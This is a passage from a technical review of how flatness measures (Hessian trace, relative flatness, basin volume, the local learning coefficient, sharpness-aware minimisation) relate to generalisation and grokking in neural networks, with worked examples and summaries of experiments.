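where w* is the minimum. Entropy is the logarithm of this volume. In work on grokking, researchers also sort the settings by test accuracy, so that they can compare the volume of memorising and generalising solutions with the same training loss.

For ε = 0.00005, the low-loss region of the example is the strip where ab lies between 0.99 and 1.01. The part of the strip with a between 1 and 2 has an area of about 0.014. Between 2 and 4 the strip is half as wide and twice as long, so the area is the same, as it is for every further doubling of a. The whole basin therefore has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues proved that this happens at every minimum of a network with one layer of rectified units, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero. All such minima are equally flat by this measure, so it cannot distinguish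 between them unless one limits the region.

Any limit on the parameters makes the measure depend on scale again. If a and b must both lie between −10 and 10, the low-loss area in the example is about 0.18, including the matching strip where both are negative. Making both ranges ten times as wide doubles this to 0.37. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer limit, weighting each setting by a prior density. This can make the total finite, but the total then depends on the chosen density.

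Rescaling the layers can also change the volume of a region when the layers have different numbers of weights. If the first layer has n₁ weights and the second has n₂, multiplying the first by α and dividing the second by α scales the volume by α^(n₁ − n₂). In the example, stretching a and shrinking b by the same factor preserves area, but with 1,000 weights in the first layer and 900 in the second, doubling the first and halving the second multiplies the volume by 2¹⁰⁰.

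Measuring the volume takes a lot of computation because low-loss settings are so rare. In the 20 × 20 box, they take up about one part in 2,200, and in a network with thousands of weights, random guesses would practically never find one. Physicists have the same problem when they count the states of a magnet at each energy. *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models*, by Wang and Landau, gives the standard solution. Their method takes a random walk through the states and keeps a running estimate of how many there are at each energy. It steers the walk away from energies with high estimates and raises the estimate for each energy it visits. When the walk visits all energies equally often, the estimates are close to the true counts, up to a common factor. Wang and Landau also ran the walk over two quantities at once, which is necessary for counting settings by both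 training loss and test accuracy.

### The local learning coefficient

The last measure ignores the volume itself and asks how fast it shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient λ at a minimum through

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m − 1),

where V counts only settings near that minimum. The constant c depends on the curvature, and m is a whole number, often 1, in which case the last factor disappears. Each halving of the tolerance then divides the volume by 2^λ. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the basin is roomier at small tolerances.

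If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, λ is d/2. It is lower when some directions leave the loss unchanged, or change it more slowly than a quadratic would. If the zero-loss settings form a smooth curve or surface, and the loss rises quadratically away from it, λ is half the number of directions that lead off it. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) uses this rule for a small network with two hidden dimensions. One of the network's solutions constrains three more weights than another, so its λ is 8.5 rather than 7.

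In the example, the zero-loss settings form a curve in a plane. Only one direction leads off the curve, so λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The strip of low-loss settings around the curve is about seven times narrower at the second point, but this changes only c. Near either point, reducing the loss tolerance to a quarter halves the strip's area.

Lau and colleagues proved that no smooth, invertible change of variables alters the coefficient. This is a much stronger guarantee than surviving rescaling, and it answers a second objection from Dinh and colleagues, that the choice of coordinates for weight space is itself arbitrary. Suppose that the example stores a number c and computes b as c³. It can represent the same functions, but the measures change as follows:

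| Measure | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) | (1, 1), with b = c³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 | 10 |
| Worst loss within a distance of 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Relative flatness, output layer | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Volume of the whole basin | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Learning coefficient | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The drawback of this stability is that the coefficient ignores many differences between minima. Two minima with the same number of flat directions can have the same λ even if one valley is a thousand times wider than the other. λ is also defined in a limit, whereas a real training run stops at some finite loss.

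To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues take noisy gradient steps around the trained weights w*, with an extra force that pulls the weights back towards w*. The estimate is

(n / log n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*),

where n is the number of training examples. Each sample costs about as much as one ordinary training step, so the method works for networks with up to 100 million weights. In theory, a steeper valley keeps the walk closer to the floor, so the average loss is the same. But the pull towards w* depends on ordinary distance, so the estimate is not perfectly stable under rescaling. For n = 1,000 and a pull of strength 100, the formula would give about 0.37 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1).

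The coefficient is defined using the loss over all possible data but estimated using the loss on the training set. This difference matters for grokking because a memorising solution is a minimum of the training loss only. Cullen and colleagues therefore apply the coefficient directly to the training loss.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Experiments on flatness also need a way to change it. The usual tool is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Instead of the loss at the current weights, SAM aims to lower the worst loss within a distance ρ of them:

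L_SAM(w) = max L(w + v), over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ.

Finding the true maximum at each step would be too slow. SAM takes one step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Each update needs two gradient computations instead of one, so Foret and colleagues gave ordinary training up to twice as many passes through the data to compensate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, SAM still lowered one network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%.

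Minimising SAM's objective is related to minimising curvature, but not equivalent to it. Away from a minimum, the increase from the current loss to the worst nearby loss depends mainly on the gradient. At (1, 0.5) in the example, with ρ = 0.05, the gradient adds about 0.028 to the loss and the curvature adds at most 0.00125. The increase becomes ½ρ² times the largest Hessian eigenvalue only close to a minimum, as Andriushchenko and colleagues show for small ρ.

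The measure of sharpness that SAM reduces depends on how many training examples each step uses. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, proved that SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue when each step uses the whole training set, and the trace when each step uses a single example. Suppose one zero-loss solution has non-zero eigenvalues of 4 and 4, and another has 6 and 1. Whole-set SAM would favour the first, which has the smaller maximum, while single-example SAM would favour the second, which has the smaller trace. The proofs assume small steps, a small ρ and minima that form a smooth surface, and they do not cover the intermediate batch sizes that most training uses.

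Foret and colleagues found in an initial experiment that a more exact gradient of SAM's objective, L_SAM, gave worse results, so SAM's success may not come from minimising that objective. Harwani notes that SAM's single uphill step approximates the worst nearby loss poorly when ρ is large. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with SAM often ended in sharper minima than classifiers trained without regularisation, even when measured by relative flatness, but performed better on new images.

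SAM can also reduce curvature without changing what the network computes, so lower curvature after training with SAM is not evidence of new features. In the example, ordinary gradient descent with small steps stops when it reaches the valley floor. SAM keeps drifting along the floor from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), where the largest eigenvalue is lowest, although f(x) = x throughout. Weight decay moves the weights in the same direction, because the trace in this model equals the squared weight norm, a² + b².

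### The confidence objection

Relative flatness withstands the rescaling of whole layers, but it still changes when a classifier becomes more confident. To see this, turn the example into a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of abx. It gives the positive class a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−abx)), and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right class. The training example is x = 1, in the positive class. Every positive value of ab leads to the same decision on every input, but the relative flatness of the output layer is now (ab)² × p(1 − p):

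| ab | Probability of the right class | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 0.0000008 |

Increasing ab from 5 to 20 makes the solution look about 200,000 times flatter without changing any decision, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as confidence grows, much faster than (ab)² increases. Harwani raises this objection to the measure Han and colleagues used, since the factor 1 − ‖p‖² in their shortcut shrinks in the same way.

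Han and colleagues prove the same effect for a network in which the features of all examples in a class have merged into one point and the points for different classes are evenly spaced. As the scale of the last layer's weights increases, the proof's upper bound on relative flatness eventually falls exponentially. The features can stay fixed while the weights grow, so the network only has to become more confident for the bound to fall, although Han and colleagues present this as a way for merged features to lead to flatness.

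The other measures have the same weakness. In the classifier, p(1 − p) also multiplies the trace, and Andriushchenko and colleagues show that adaptive sharpness changes when one rescales a linear classifier that gets every training example right. The learning coefficient's guarantee does not help, because a more confident network computes different probabilities, so it is not the same function in new coordinates. The coefficient's definition also does not strictly apply in this example, because the loss has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights.

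Andriushchenko and colleagues divide each input's scores by their standard deviation across the possible answers before computing the loss, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. Without such a control, a fall in relative flatness during grokking may reflect only the growth in scores that Prieto and colleagues described. Likewise, in the comparison by Mason-Williams and colleagues, classifiers trained without regularisation may look flatter partly because they are more confident.

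## The argument from flat basins to stable features

The idea that features last because they sit in a flat region combines several claims:

1. In a flat region, small changes to the weights leave the training loss low.
2. A small change to one layer's weights acts like a small change to the features that enter the layer. A flat solution therefore tolerates noise in its features.
3. If the training examples represent the data well, and the right answer stays the same for nearby features, then a network that tolerates feature noise generalises.
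4. Noise and large steps during training drive networks towards flat regions.
5. The features that a network learns there should therefore last.

The mathematics for the first three comes from Petzka and colleagues. The last goes beyond anything they prove.

### From weight noise to feature noise

The first claim is true by definition once one specifies the size and direction of the changes. Direction matters a great deal. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) found that even around sharp minima, the loss rose steeply along only about 5% of the dimensions of weight space. Many changes can therefore leave the loss low at a sharp solution too.

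The second claim rests on an identity. Let φ be the list of features that enters a layer, w the layer's weights, and A a matrix that rescales or mixes the features. Then

(w + wA)φ = w(φ + Aφ).

Suppose the weights w are (2, 1) and the features φ are (1, 3), so the layer's output is 5. Raising the first feature by 10% gives 2 × 1.1 + 3 = 5.2. Raising the first weight by 10% instead gives 2.2 × 1 + 3, which is also 5.2.

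Petzka and colleagues use this to turn flatness into a statement about features. They perturb every feature list by a random rotation of itself, scaled down to a fraction δ of its length. At a minimum of the training loss, and if the right answers don't change, the loss rises on average by about

δ²κ / (2m),

where κ is relative flatness and m is the number of features. The random rotations spread the change evenly over all m features, which leaves only the traces that make up κ. With 512 features, a κ of 100 and a δ of 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.001.

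This result is an average, so perturbations in some directions can do far more damage. It also assumes that every earlier layer is fixed. A low κ shows that the layer can still use slightly altered features, but not that the features would stay the same if the weights that produce them changed.

### From feature noise to new data

Petzka and colleagues extend the argument from noise to unseen data by surrounding each training example with a small cloud of nearby feature values. The gap between test loss and training loss is then exactly the sum of two terms. The first measures how badly the clouds match the real distribution of data, and the second measures how much the loss rises inside them. If the clouds match the data well and the right answer is constant within each cloud, the first term is near zero and the second is about δ²κ/(2m), so flatness controls the gap.

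They used artificial data to test the condition that labels are locally constant. Each of the two classes consisted of two clusters, and for each distance between the clusters they drew 100 datasets of 500 examples. Relative flatness correlated with the gap when the classes were far apart, and the correlation vanished when labels were not locally constant. They also compared 110 minima of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, reached with different initial weights, learning rates, batch sizes and optimisers. Relative flatness tracked the gap more closely than the Hessian trace, the weight norm or two other measures did.

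Their guarantee for a finite training set is much weaker. With n examples and m features, the bound shrinks as n^(−2/(4 + m)). Halving it takes 128 times as much data with 10 features, and 2²⁵⁸ times as much with 512. Petzka and colleagues point out that real data can be far easier than this worst case, but the bound gives no useful number for a network of ordinary size.

The more serious problem is that the argument assumes good features instead of explaining them. Petzka and colleagues state that they assume the representation is reasonable and keeps the information the answer requires. Modular addition shows how strong this assumption is. Once a network represents sums as angles, a slight shift in the features still leaves the right answer with the highest score, so labels are locally constant. Before that, the training pairs may form neat clusters while unseen pairs land in the wrong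 ones. Han and colleagues describe this possibility and conclude that a flat network with unrepresentative features does not generalise. In their experiments, representativeness improved only as the networks began to generalise, so the condition that makes flatness useful appears at the same time as the generalisation the argument is supposed to explain.

### Flat solutions that memorise

A memorising solution can be as flat as any solution that fits the data. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) proves this for a task where each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two.

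One of their two-layer networks has a separate hidden unit for each training example, which responds only to that example. With inputs of d = 30 numbers and 100 training examples, it outputs zero for all but 100 of the roughly 1.1 billion possible inputs. Another network has four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and is always right. Both have a Hessian trace of 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3, the lowest value possible for a network of this kind that fits the data exactly. The trace depends only on what happens at the training inputs, and at each of these both networks have one active hidden unit with equally well-balanced weights.

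The result depends on small details of the architecture. The next table compares the proofs with experiments in which Wen and colleagues trained networks with SAM, using one example at a time.

| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias terms | yes | yes |
| With bias terms | no | no |
| With simplified batch normalisation | yes | yes |
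| With simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

A bias term is a constant that a unit adds to its input, and the two kinds of normalisation rescale the hidden activity. In the network with bias terms, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but it performed much worse on new inputs, and its test performance began to deteriorate after 4,000 epochs. In the network with layer normalisation, SAM found a solution that generalised, although equally flat memorising solutions existed, so something other than flatness must have led SAM to it.

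The other two rows support the argument. Without bias terms, the flattest solutions generalise from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, whereas a model with fixed features needs about d². With batch normalisation and a sufficiently varied training set, the flattest solutions put almost all their first-layer weight on the two inputs that matter. A trained network came close to this, with a weight norm of about 42.5 for each relevant input and at most 5.65 for any other. Flatness can therefore select the right features, but only with a suitable architecture and suitable data.

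Relative flatness distinguishes between the two networks with equal traces. For the output layer, κ is 200 for the lookup table, which needs 100 output weights, and 8 for the network with four units. But a deeper network could look up the answers in its earlier layers and pass on just two features, one for each stored answer. Its κ would then be 4, the same as for a deeper network that had computed the true answer, so we can't determine from a measure taken at one layer how the earlier layers produced their features.

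### The argument from description length

An older argument that does not involve features also links flatness to generalisation. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) start from the number of bits needed to describe a network. Each weight needs many digits at a sharp minimum, where a small rounding error would greatly increase the network's error, but only a rough value at a flat one.

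Suppose each weight lies between −8 and 8. Specifying it to within 0.5 takes 4 bits, and specifying it to within 0.0005 takes about 14. A network of 1,000 weights therefore needs about 4,000 bits in the first case and 14,000 in the second. Far fewer networks have short descriptions than long ones, so it is less likely that any of the short-description networks fits the training data by luck.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used this idea to build a training method that searches for a large box in weight space within which the network's outputs hardly change. They tested it on 200 noisy points, for which the lowest achievable error was 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this limit, while ten trained with the new method ended at most 0.25 points above it. But the method also switched off all but one hidden unit, so the benefit may have come from the smaller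 network.

Tolerance to rounding is only one way for a network to be simple, which weakens the argument. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that a network can carry out a short algorithm, such as the one for modular addition, with weights that tolerate little noise. Rescaling the layers also changes the count of bits, so the objection from Dinh and colleagues applies here too.

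### Why training might end in flat regions

Gradient descent cannot settle in a valley too sharply curved for its step size. If the curvature in some direction is h and the step size is η, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom in that direction by 1 − ηh. When h is above 2/η, the distance grows and the weights leave the valley. A step size of 0.01 therefore rules out curvatures above 200. Andriushchenko and colleagues review studies of gradient descent on the whole training set in which the largest Hessian eigenvalue became inversely proportional to the step size. They also cite proofs that random noise in the labels reduces the Hessian's trace.

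Keskar and colleagues argue that the noise from small batches throws the weights out of sharp basins but is too weak to throw them out of flat ones. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. Their sharpness score is the largest percentage rise in the loss that they could find in a tiny box around the weights. Three of the networks gave these results:

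| Data | Test accuracy, small and large batches | Sharpness, small and large batches |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.0% and 97.8% | 1.2 and 205 |
| CIFAR-10 images, deeper network | 89.2% and 87.3% | 8.7 and 925 |
| CIFAR-100 images, deeper network | 63.1% and 57.8% | 12.8 and 422 |

Large batches led to sharper minima and lower test accuracy in all six networks. But a large rise in sharpness did not always come with a large drop in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose by a factor of about 170, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

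Another reason to expect flat solutions is that they occupy more of the space of possible weights. If one basin is twice as wide as another along each of N weights, its volume is 2^N times as large, so almost any search is more likely to end there. Fan and colleagues tested this by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set. The resulting networks still fitted the original data but did badly on new data, and were usually in much smaller basins. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the original data was enough to produce a visible difference.

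These mechanisms make it plausible that training favours flat regions. But they act only on the training loss, so they cannot favour a generalising solution over a memorising one that is equally flat. The 2/η limit applies to plain gradient descent, whereas most grokking experiments use the adaptive optimiser AdamW.

The essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, takes the idea much further and proposes training extremely large models at very high learning rates on small, diverse and heavily filtered datasets. The large steps would "catapult" the model into a basin where it generalises as well as people do, although it would perform poorly until near the end of training. Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely" to be correct. Lyle and colleagues did start grokking in a stuck network by raising its learning rate, but the network was a small transformer trained on modular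 addition.

### How well sharpness predicts generalisation

After the results on batch size, researchers tested the link between flatness and generalization on larger collections of networks. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures across over 10,000 convolutional networks, a standard design for images. Measures based on flatness predicted generalization better than those based on weight norms or the margin between classes, and the study became a main source of support for the link.

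The support was weaker than it sounded. Two of the measures, which combined sharpness with the weight norm, had rank correlations with generalisation of only 0.360 and 0.398, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite these scores in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* and add that leaving out the norm made little difference. Critics also objected that the study's averaging could hide cases where a measure failed.

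Andriushchenko and colleagues then measured adaptive sharpness in more modern networks. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but sharpness did not distinguish the models with low error from those with high error. When sharpness was not corrected for the models' confidence, the flattest models tended to have the highest error. They also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds. On one set of unusual sentences, the copies' error ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation between sharpness and error did not exceed 0.04 on any test.

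Some of these networks had not fitted their training data closely, so the team also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks trained with the same image alterations, flatter ones generalised better. This pattern did not hold when the team pooled the groups, and it was absent or reversed in the transformers. Sharpness was correlated with the learning rate, and flatness appears to help where a high learning rate helps.

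A small model shows why no single measure can work everywhere. It multiplies each input by a coefficient, which it stores as a product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, and worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. The coefficients (2, 0, 0) are therefore flatter than (1, 1, 1) on average, 2 against 3, but sharper in the worst case, 2 against 1. Average-case sharpness is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness if they all do, so choosing between them requires knowing something about the right answer.

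### Sharper solutions that generalise better

Two studies from late 2025 describe families of sharp solutions that generalise well. Fan and colleagues trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 MNIST digits and measured each network's basin using the loss on the same small set of examples. The networks trained on only those examples had the largest basins and the worst test accuracy. In one design, test accuracy was 67.5% after training on 60 digits and 97.7% after training on all 60,000.

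With the training set fixed, the usual pattern returned. SAM and small batches both led to larger basins and somewhat better accuracy. Fan and colleagues conclude that most sharp minima are bad but a few are excellent, and that training cannot find the excellent ones until more data has shrunk the competing basins. Basins shrank steadily as the data grew. On MNIST, each tenfold increase in data reduced the largest distance the weights could move by about a third.

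Some of the difference between basins may come from how confident the networks are in their predictions. A network that trains on only 60 examples can push its loss on them very close to zero, so the loss has further to rise before it reaches 0.1, the cut-off that marks the edge of the basin. The team found similar trends with other cut-offs, but a lower starting loss would still have further to rise with any of them.

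Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that the right amount of sharpness depends on the function a network has to learn. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but the solutions became sharper as the gap narrowed, by both relative flatness and a second measure. A boundary that passes through a narrow gap leaves less room for error in the weights.

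Their larger experiments support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, randomly rotating and cropping the training images raised κ from 35 to 2,903 in one network, and test accuracy from 72.0% to 88.6%. Adding SAM raised κ to 4,971 and accuracy to 90.8%. The sharper networks also performed better on corrupted images. The team found no range of sharpness that was best across all their tasks and architectures.

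The plain networks were also overconfident. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points for the most accurate networks. Part of the difference in κ may therefore reflect confidence, but a low κ by itself is not a sign of good features.

Cheng and colleagues offer a partial defence of flatness. They pair sharpness with a measure of complexity and compare networks where one is both flatter and less complex than the other. With well-chosen measures, the flatter, less complex network usually generalised better across a range of architectures, optimisers and datasets. Sharpness worked much better when they measured it with larger perturbations, and classical curvature could fail. The most robust measure of complexity was the size of the differences between a network's output scores. Those differences grow with confidence, so this pairing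 may work partly by penalising networks that look flat only because they are confident. Some settings remained unexplained.

### From random noise to further training

Even if a network has reached a flat region and generalises, its features might still change, because many different sets of features can produce a low loss. In grokking, for example, the features change while the training loss stays close to zero.

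The theorem about feature noise also concerns small random changes, whereas further training moves the weights in particular directions. Take a network with a million weights, a Hessian trace of 1,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 100. A random step of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.000005 on average. A step of the same length in the steepest direction raises it by 0.5, or 100,000 times as much. Training can also take many steps in the same direction. A thousand steps of length 0.001 cover a distance of 1 if they all point the same way, but only about 0.03 if their directions are random.

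The argument does not limit which way a new task will push the weights, because flatness describes the loss on the old data and the new gradient comes from different data. A flat region would still help if further training moved the weights a short way in directions where the old loss barely rises. Experiments on forgetting can test whether it does.

One result from Andriushchenko and colleagues suggests that the training conditions that produce flatness can also damage useful features. They studied 71 versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, that others had trained further on ImageNet photographs. Flatter versions did consistently worse on drawings, sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. Higher learning rates were associated with both flatter solutions and more errors on these unfamiliar images. The team's proposed explanation is that small learning rates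 change CLIP's original features less, and that those features are more robust because they come from a much larger dataset.

This correlation comes from models that differed in several training settings, so it does not show that flatness caused the harm. But it puts the fourth claim in tension with the fifth, because the large steps that lead to flat regions also overwrite what a network has already learned.

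## Experiments that make solutions sharper or flatter during grokking

Flatness and generalisation often appear together, but weight decay or some other process could produce both. Two studies try to isolate the effect of flatness by changing it deliberately. Han and colleagues trained networks to favour sharp solutions, found that they generalised worse, and concluded that generalisation requires flatness. Harwani used SAM to make networks flatter and found that they continued to memorise. Both findings could be right, because flatness might be necessary for generalisation without being sufficient.

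### Neural collapse begins before flatness

Han and colleagues compared relative flatness with neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in the training of classifiers. A fully collapsed network has four properties:

- All training examples of a class have the same representation in the last hidden layer.
- The points that represent the classes are evenly spaced.
- The last layer's weights for each class point towards that class's point, measured from the centre of all the points.
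- The network assigns each input to the class whose point is nearest.

For each pair of classes, their clustering score averages the spread within the two classes and divides it by the squared distance between the class centres. If both classes have a spread of 1, the pair adds 0.25 to the score when the centres are 2 apart and 0.01 when they are 10 apart. A low score means tight, well-separated clusters.

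In a two-layer transformer that learned modular arithmetic from half the table, this collapse score was already falling while the network was memorising. Relative flatness, κ, stayed high until about when the network began to generalise, then dropped sharply. Flatness therefore marked the onset of generalisation better than collapse did. But κ fell as generalisation began, not before, so the timing does not show which caused which.

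To test whether collapse is necessary, the team trained a standard 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with a reward for a high clustering score. The clusters loosened, but accuracy did not fall and κ stayed low. This is good evidence that an image classifier can generalise without collapse, but weaker evidence about grokking, because the network learned CIFAR-10 without a delay.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, give clustering a larger role. They prove an upper limit on the error rate that depends on how tightly all of a class's possible examples, including unseen ones, cluster together. With two classes, if a class's average representation lies on the correct side of the boundary at a distance m, and the variance around it is v, the network misclassifies at most 1/(1 + m²/v) of that class. For m = 0.3 and v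 = 0.01, the limit is 10%, and halving v lowers it to about 5%. They also show that training examples can cluster long after the network has fitted them, depending on the weight decay, which would explain a delay in generalisation.

These results are compatible with those of Han and colleagues. Tight clusters of new data are enough for good accuracy if they lie on the right side of the decision boundary, but networks can also generalise without them. The transformer's clustering score fell early, but it was measured only on training examples, so it does not show that unseen examples had joined the right clusters.

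### Rewarding sharpness

Han and colleagues then trained networks to minimise

training loss − s × κ,

where s is the strength of the reward. High values of κ mean a sharp solution, so the reward pushes the network away from flat ones. They used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, and SST-5, a set of sentences from film reviews with five possible ratings, as well as CIFAR-10.

| Data and network | Accuracy without reward | Accuracy with reward | κ with reward | Ceiling on κ |
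|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer image network | 78% | 60% | 2,209.94 | 2,250 |
| ImageNet-100, small image transformer | 43% | 38% | 22,212.75 | 22,275 |
| SST-5, TinyBERT language model | 44% | 38% | above 700 | 720 |
| SST-5, DistilGPT2 language model | 45% | 37% | above 600 | 720 |

All these networks reached nearly 100% training accuracy. When the team removed the reward at epoch 200 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on new images recovered to about 78%, and κ fell to 1.91 by the end of training. When they removed it at epoch 150 on ImageNet-100, accuracy returned to roughly its normal level, and κ fell to 313.22.

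Han and colleagues compare this delayed improvement to grokking. But the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was never near chance, which is 10% for ten classes, and the gain on ImageNet-100 was only about five percentage points.

The recovery also had several possible causes. When the team removed the reward from the CIFAR-10 run, they raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, let it decay gradually, and added weight decay. They made similar changes in the other runs to help the networks escape sharp minima. Lyle and colleagues had started grokking in a stuck network by raising the learning rate alone, so the higher learning rate is a serious alternative explanation for the recovery.

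### Sharpness or uncertainty?

Han and colleagues computed κ with the last-layer shortcut, which multiplies the squared norm of the layer's weights, the squared length of its input features and an uncertainty term, 1 − ‖p‖². The reward conflicts with the training loss, because lowering the loss makes the network more certain, which shrinks the uncertainty term and so lowers κ. A weak reward soon has no effect, and a strong one can make the weights grow until training breaks down.

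To keep training stable, the team fixed the feature length at 1 and capped the norm of the last layer's weights, at 50 for CIFAR-10. They also halved the output scores when computing the reward, which makes the probabilities more even. The limits on the features and weights produce the ceilings in the table. With ten classes, the uncertainty term is at most 0.9, when all classes are equally likely, so κ can't exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250.

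The CIFAR-10 network reached 98% of its ceiling, and the ImageNet-100 network 99.7%. The CIFAR-10 network therefore gave the right class an average probability of at most about 22% on the training images, or about 42% if the reported κ also uses halved scores, even though it picked the right class almost every time.

The size of the reward explains why. At the strength used, s = 0.01, a κ of 2,210 lowers the total loss by 22, while spreading the probability evenly over ten classes adds only 2.3 to the training loss. The experiment therefore does not isolate sharpness, because it compares a confident network with one that was strongly rewarded for uncertain predictions and large output weights. The theorem by Petzka and colleagues about feature noise also assumes the network is at a minimum of the training loss, and the sharp network was not close to one.

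Milder settings count against the claim that flatness is necessary. With s = 0.001, κ stayed high but accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With the weight cap lowered to 20, accuracy was about 75%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an intermediate reward can produce a sharp minimum with little loss of accuracy. Each check used a single random seed, but the results fit the abstract's phrase "potentially necessary" better than the paper's title, which omits the qualification.

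### Flat networks that keep memorising

Harwani ran the opposite experiment, training transformers with one or two layers on addition modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the pairs. Runs used weight decay, SAM, both or neither. Harwani tried nine values of SAM's radius ρ, from 0.01 to 1.25, with five random seeds for each combination of network and prime. A run counted as grokking if it exceeded 99% accuracy on both training and validation pairs. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone grokked, while 99% of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, did.

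The table gives results for the one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. Runs with SAM used ρ = 0.75. Low values in the last three columns mean the solution is flat.

| Training | Runs that grokked | Grokking epoch | Final validation accuracy | Han and colleagues' measure | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Eigenvalue divided by squared weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 5 | none | 26% | 26.8 | 0.0017 | 0.00000039 |
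| SAM | 0 of 5 | none | 36% | 0.26 | 0.000036 | 0.0000000087 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 11,169 | 99.9% | 15.2 | 0.16 | 0.000070 |
| SAM and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 3,290 | 99.8% | 784 | 0.92 | 0.00095 |

SAM alone gave the flattest networks by all three measures. Compared with training without either method, it made the largest eigenvalue about 47 times smaller and Han and colleagues' measure about 100 times smaller. A low value on any of these measures is therefore not enough for grokking.

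The size of the differences is harder to interpret, because the confidence objection applies to all three measures. The scores of networks without weight decay can keep growing, which may partly explain why these networks look flatter than the ones that grokked.

SAM alone may also have helped a little. The one-layer transformer reached an average validation accuracy on addition modulo 113 of 45% with SAM at the same radius, and 31% with neither method. The results varied widely between seeds, and some of these networks might have grokked with more training.

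The two-layer results need more caution. All five weight-decay runs modulo 113 grokked, but their final validation accuracy averaged only 88%, and their largest eigenvalue was about 59,000. At least some of these networks had lost accuracy after grokking, so this eigenvalue does not measure the sharpness of a good solution.

### How much faster is SAM?

SAM sped up grokking when Harwani combined it with weight decay. But SAM needs two gradient computations per step, so the speed-up in compute is half the speed-up in epochs. The next table uses the best radius in each setting.

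| Network and task | Best radius ρ | Speed-up in epochs | Speed-up per gradient computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, modulo 97 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| One layer, modulo 113 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Two layers, modulo 113 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Two layers, modulo 97 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

With SAM, the one-layer transformers grokked with less computation, while the two-layer ones needed as much or more. Choosing the best of nine radii also makes SAM look better than it is, because the grokking epoch varied greatly between seeds. With weight decay alone, for example, the one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 took 5,538 epochs to grok, give or take about 3,000.

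Harwani attributes the speed-up to flatness. The speed-up tended to grow with the radius and then shrink at large radii, where SAM's approximation becomes inaccurate. However, the networks that grokked faster did not end up flatter in the one-layer experiments. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, the largest eigenvalue was higher with SAM and weight decay than with weight decay alone. SAM might still have led the networks through flatter regions during training, but the final measurements cannot show this.

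The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-10, SST-5, MNIST and IMDb, where SAM with weight decay reached a chosen accuracy in fewer epochs. The chosen accuracy was sometimes low, such as 54% on IMDb, where guessing gives about 50%. Harwani accepts that these experiments cannot isolate what causes generalisation.

### Equal trace, different networks

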